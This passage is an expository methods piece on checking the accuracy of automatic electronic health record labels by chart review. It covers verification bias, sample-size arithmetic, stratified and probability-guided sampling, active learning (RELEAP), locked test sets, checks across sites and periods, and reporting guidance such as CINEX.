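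Without this scaling, the label would appear to find 85 of 87 cases, a sensitivity of 0.98. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* calls this error verification bias. In its example of 1,100 patients, the bias raises the sensitivity estimate from 0.62 to 0.94. The PPV and NPV stay correct because each is calculated within only one of the two groups.

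Scaling removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. Two missed cases in 200 charts are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3.6%, or 26 to 339 missed cases among the 9,500 negatives. Sensitivity could therefore lie between 0.56 and 0.94, even if the PPV is exactly 0.85. If the reviewers had found no missed cases, there could still be about 180 among the negatives, and sensitivity could be as low as 0.70.

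Published intervals do not always reflect this. *An Online Tool* gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.68 for its corrected sensitivity of 0.62, which looks far too narrow. The estimate depends on 3 missed cases in 50 negative charts, and the method used above gives about 0.38 to 0.83.

### How many charts to review

The number of charts depends on how wide an interval the researchers can accept. For the PPV, it is roughly

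n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected PPV and d is the acceptable margin on either side. An expected PPV of 0.85 with a margin of 0.05 requires 196 positive charts. Extra charts bring diminishing returns. According to *A strategy for validation of variables derived from large-scale electronic health record data*, increasing the sample from 100 to 250 charts raises the lower limit for a PPV of 0.85 from 0.78 to only 0.81.

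Sensitivity usually takes more work to estimate. In the example, if reviewers read 1,000 negatives instead of 200 and found ten missed cases, the range for sensitivity would narrow to 0.71–0.89.

Reviewing fewer negatives is enough when the outcome is common. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance of development, validation, and evaluation of algorithms for populating health status*, tested a model for identifying sepsis in intensive care patients in China. They reviewed the charts of 100 patients the model had labelled positive and 150 it had labelled negative, then scaled the results up to all patients. Sensitivity was 81.0%, with an interval of 74.5% to 88.3%. About 8% of the negatives were missed cases, so the 150 negative charts contained enough of them for a reasonably stable estimate.

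### Which charts to choose

The choice of charts determines which measures the review can estimate.

| Design | Charts selected | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every patient has the same chance | Needs no weights | Contains few cases of a rare outcome |
| Stratified by label | Fixed numbers of positives and negatives | Precise PPV | Sensitivity and specificity need weights |
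| Probability-guided | Fixed numbers from bands of predicted probability | Covers likely, unlikely and doubtful cases | Overall accuracy needs weights for each band |
| Active selection | Charts expected to improve the model most | Efficient for training | Unsuitable for testing unless the chances of selection are known |

Researchers sometimes start from known cases and known non-cases instead, for example from a disease registry. Wang and colleagues warn that this distorts the PPV and NPV, because the share of cases in the sample differs from that in the population.

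*An Online Tool* presents extra sampling of positives as a way to estimate both PPV and sensitivity more precisely. In the example of 10,000 patients, it helps only the PPV. A simple random sample of 300 charts would contain about 15 positives and 16 true cases. If 13 of the 15 positives were correct and the label had found 13 of the 16 cases, the intervals would be:

| Design, 300 charts | PPV | Sensitivity |
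|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 0.62–0.96 | 0.57–0.93 |
| 100 positives and 200 negatives | 0.77–0.91 | 0.56–0.94 |

Stratifying does not improve the sensitivity estimate here because almost all the uncertainty comes from the negatives, and the random sample contains more of them (285).

Dividing the negatives by risk before sampling can make the estimate of missed cases more precise. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 negatives have some weak sign of the outcome, such as a related code, and 75 of the 95 missed cases are among them. Reading 100 charts from this group and 100 from the other 9,000 would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases from 67 to 46. But each chart from the larger group would represent 90 patients. If reviewers found 15 cases in the first group and none in the second, the estimated sensitivity would be 0.85, but finding one case in the second group would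 lower it to 0.72.

### Choosing anaphylaxis charts by predicted probability

Hong and colleagues tried probability-guided selection on the 1,028 possible anaphylaxis encounters at Kaiser Permanente Washington. They ran several versions of PheNorm, MAP and sureLDA, and for each version they selected 200 encounters: 80 with probabilities in the highest tenth, 80 in the lowest tenth, and 40 in between, where the algorithm was least certain. They compared these samples with the 145 randomly chosen encounters that reviewers had already read. The ranges below cover the four versions in their main comparison.

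| Characteristic | Random sample | Probability-guided samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average mentions of anaphylaxis in the notes | 3.1 | 4.8–6.6 |
| Average number of anaphylaxis codes | 1.14 | 0.86–1.05 |
| Received epinephrine | 62% | 69–74% |
| Received an antihistamine | 63% | 71–77% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the method efficiently identifies cases with detailed documentation. However, they had no chart-reviewed outcomes for the selected samples, so they could not tell whether the samples contained more real cases or gave better estimates of accuracy. The increase in mentions is unsurprising, because the algorithms use mentions to calculate the probabilities.

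This dataset was also a fairly easy test of the method. In Williamson and colleagues' anaphylaxis study, which used the same Kaiser encounters, reviewers confirmed anaphylaxis in 58 of the 145 they read (40%), so simple random sampling already provided plenty of cases. Probability-guided selection helps more when cases are rare.

To estimate accuracy from such a sample, researchers would have to weight it heavily. The top 10% contains about 103 encounters, so each of the 80 selected represents about 1.3 encounters. If the 40 middle encounters come from the remaining 80% of the data, each represents about 20. If they come from a narrower band, the encounters outside it have no chance of selection, so weighting cannot account for them.

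### Active selection and RELEAP

Active selection, usually called active learning, looks for the patients whose correct labels would most improve a model. *RELEAP* (Yang, Pollak and colleagues, 2026) used it to improve smoking labels for a model that predicts lung cancer. Among 238,119 patients at Duke University Health System, only 9% had a diagnosis code related to smoking, although about 30% had reported a history of smoking.

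RELEAP starts with labels based on codes and replaces them with better ones, 2,000 patients at a time. It scores patients in three ways:

- how uncertain the current model is about them;
- how much they differ from patients who already have a better label;
- how much seven versions of a model disagree about them.

A reinforcement learning program adjusts the weight of each score according to how much the last batch improved the prediction of lung cancer.

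Replacing 82,000 labels raised the AUC from 0.774 to 0.807, the same as with better labels for everyone. Choosing patients by uncertainty alone also reached 0.807, so the more complicated method had no advantage in final AUC. Yang and colleagues see its benefit as steadier performance across several measures. In their simulations, the choice of strategy mattered more when the outcome affected 1% of patients than when it affected 10% or 30%.

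The study does not show how well active selection works with chart review, because its better labels were also automatic. They combined patients' reports with what a language model found in the notes. Chart review took an hour per patient in the study of the allostatic load index. At that rate, one person would need about 40 years to produce 82,000 labels. A project that can review only a few hundred charts would need evidence from a study that used far fewer labels.

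Charts chosen because their labels are uncertain are useful for training or for finding faults in a prompt, but accuracy should be measured on a separate random or weighted sample. A sample with many uncertain cases will usually make the labels look less accurate than they are.

### Matching the check to the use

Whether a label is good enough depends on its purpose. *Validation study of case-identifying algorithms for severe hypoglycemia using hospital administrative data* compared definitions of dangerously low blood sugar in Japanese hospital data. Requiring both a diagnosis and a prescription for concentrated glucose gave a PPV of 0.78 and a sensitivity of 0.39. Requiring only a diagnosis, excluding suspected ones, gave a PPV of 0.50 and a sensitivity of 0.65. For every 100 real cases, the strict definition finds 39 with 11 false positives, while the looser one finds 65 with 65 false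 positives.

The strict definition is better for selecting patients who must have the condition. In *Optimizing Use of Real‐World Data in Regulatory Decision Making for Medical Devices*, Cafri, Bourgeois and Coplan (2026) recommend a PPV at or close to 1 when codes identify the condition that a device is treating. Each false positive would add a patient whose result provides no evidence about that use of the device. Missing some eligible patients mostly makes the study smaller, but it can also make the sample less representative if the label finds mainly severe cases.

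Safety surveillance usually needs high sensitivity, because reviewers can reject false alarms but won't see cases that the label missed. *PhenoFit* (Wiley, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice for rare diseases, where there may be few enough flagged patients for people to review them all.

Without that review, the accuracy measure to prioritise depends on how the study uses the labels. For outcomes, Cafri and colleagues recommend maximising specificity if the study estimates a ratio of risks, and the sum of sensitivity and specificity if it estimates a difference in risks. This assumes that error rates are the same in the groups being compared. For excluding patients who have a condition, Wang and colleagues emphasise the negative predictive value, because patients whose condition is missed would stay in the study.

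If a regression uses predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, the probabilities have to be calibrated, so that about 30% of patients with a predicted probability of 0.30 have the outcome. Reviewers can check this by dividing the probabilities into bands and comparing the average in each band with the share of patients confirmed to have the outcome. If a band's average is 0.70 but reviewers confirm the outcome in only 45% of its patients, the probabilities are too high. The AUC would not reveal this, because it depends only on how the probabilities rank patients.

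Reviewers also need to use the study's own definition of the outcome. Wiley and colleagues cite work on heart attack algorithms in which the PPV was 94.6% under the American Heart Association's criteria but 65.3% under those of a World Health Organization project.

### Keep the test charts separate

Researchers usually improve a prompt or regular expression by reading its mistakes and revising it. They need one set of charts for this and a separate, locked test set for the final version. If they revise either one after seeing the test results, the test set has become part of the development data, and they need new charts for a fair test.

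Choosing the best of several prompts by their test-set scores also tends to overstate the chosen prompt's accuracy. Suppose ten prompts are all 90% accurate, and researchers try each on 100 charts. If the prompts make their errors independently, the best one will score about 94% on average through luck alone. Prompts for the same model share many errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

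RELEAP has a related weakness. The program used its performance on a set of validation patients to adjust its selection, and Yang and colleagues reported the final AUC on the same patients. A third, held-out group would have provided a cleaner test.

In their review of language-model extraction, Chen and colleagues recommend keeping each patient and each encounter in only one part of the data. Otherwise, copied text could put almost identical notes in both the development set and the test set. They also suggest reporting accuracy separately for difficult text, such as negation, uncertainty, timing and abbreviations. A random sample may contain too few examples of such text, so researchers can add more as long as they report the added examples separately or weight them.

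### Check each site, period and patient group

Accuracy at one hospital is a poor guide to accuracy at another. A published rule for sepsis had a sensitivity of 69.7% in American hospitals, but Wang and colleagues measured 5.6% at West China Hospital, where patients, treatment practices and record systems differed. The rule labelled about 4% of intensive care patients there positive, while they expected about 36%, so they had reason to suspect a problem before anyone read a chart. Comparing the share of positive labels with a plausible rate takes little effort, but it can detect only large errors.

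Even a well-studied definition can vary widely in sensitivity from one study to another. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Validation Studies on a Diabetes Case Definition* pooled six studies of one rule and found an average sensitivity of 82.3%, with a confidence interval of 75.8% to 87.4%. The predicted sensitivity in a new study ranged from under 50% to over 90%. This wider range is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to use the rule elsewhere, because the confidence interval describes only the average across sites.

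The accuracy of diagnosis codes also varies widely across conditions. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 280 studies of these codes in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*. The middle half of the sensitivity estimates ranged from 44% to 91%, and the middle half of the specificity estimates ranged from 90% to nearly 100%. Wiley and colleagues know of no way to predict whether a method will work at a new site, and advise at least a small local validation every time.

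If coding rules, record software or clinical definitions changed during the study, reviewers should sample records from before and after each change. A label's average performance over ten years can be good even if it worked badly for two of them.

Each patient group also needs its own sample, because error rates that differ between groups can create a false difference between them. A sample large enough for the whole population may be too small for each group. If a group makes up 20% of the charts labeled positive, a random sample of 100 such charts contains about 20 from that group. If 17 of those labels are correct, the PPV is 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.95. Researchers can review extra charts from smaller groups and weight them when calculating the overall result. Comparing sensitivity between groups also requires enough charts labeled negative from each group.

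### What published guidance recommends

Wang and colleagues' guidance, known as DEVELOP-RCD, has 13 recommendations for four stages of work:

1. Look for an existing method and judge whether it suits the study's outcome and data.
2. If none is suitable, develop a new one with clinicians, epidemiologists and data specialists.
3. Validate it against a suitable reference standard, with a planned sample size, and report sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV with confidence intervals.
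4. Estimate how label errors could change the study's results, and repeat the analysis with another definition.

An earlier survey by the same group suggests that researchers often neglect these steps. Only 26.6% of the studies used a validated method, and more than half of the validation studies may have reported biased estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

A draft of the guidance recommended hiding the automatic label from chart reviewers, but the expert panel judged this unimportant and removed it. That decision is questionable, because hiding the label reduces the risk that reviewers will simply confirm it. Hiding it also takes little effort, since reviewers can receive positives and negatives in random order.

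*Advancing the Use of Longitudinal Electronic Health Records* calls for gold-standard labels on at least 100 patients when studying chronic diseases whose activity changes over time, such as relapses in multiple sclerosis. One patient can contribute labels for several periods. The labels must cover both training and validation. If 50 patients remain for testing and 25 of them have the outcome, finding 20 of the 25 gives a sensitivity of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.91. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, 100 random charts would contain one case on average. One hundred patients is a reasonable minimum for developing a method, but may be too few to test it precisely.

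CINEX is the most recent reporting guidance for studies that extract information from clinical text, including those that use language models. *The consensus-based CINEX guideline for reporting clinical information extraction studies* (Reichenpfader, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 items to report, including the exact prompts and how researchers developed them, the software versions, the data split, the period covered, agreement between annotators, and any test at another institution. With these details, a reader can judge whether a result is likely to apply elsewhere.

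CINEX covers how a study is reported, not how well it was done, so researchers could report every item even if they had tested their prompt on only 20 charts. Its first draft drew on a review of radiology studies, so it may give less attention to problems in other kinds of notes. Reichenpfader and colleagues have not yet tested whether using CINEX makes reports more complete.

### Checking again after a change

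Automatic labels can become less accurate after researchers start using them, for example when a provider replaces the language model, a hospital introduces new note-writing software, or doctors adopt a new definition of the disease. Each change requires a different check.

When the model or prompt changes, researchers can run the old and new versions on a retained set of charts with gold-standard labels. Chen and colleagues recommend doing this before every release, trying the new version for a limited period, and keeping the old one so that researchers can switch back. They also advise recording the versions of the model, prompt and settings for every run. The retained set should be separate from the locked test set, because repeated revisions will gradually fit the prompt to the retained charts.

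Checking against retained charts won't reveal a change in documentation, so reviewers also need recent charts, including negatives. If the definition of the disease changes, they have to relabel the retained charts, because the old gold-standard labels follow the previous definition.

Between reviews, researchers can monitor the share of positive labels. If an annotator normally labels 500 of 10,000 patients positive each month, chance alone will usually keep the count between about 457 and 543. A fall to 400 would be a reason to read charts, since the annotator may have started to miss cases or fewer patients may have the disease. A steady count does not prove that the labels are accurate, because new false positives can offset newly missed cases.

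Small repeat samples often miss moderate changes. If the PPV falls from 0.85 to 0.75, a comparison of 100 reviewed positives from before the change with 100 from afterward will often not show a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance of detecting the fall requires about 250 charts from each period.
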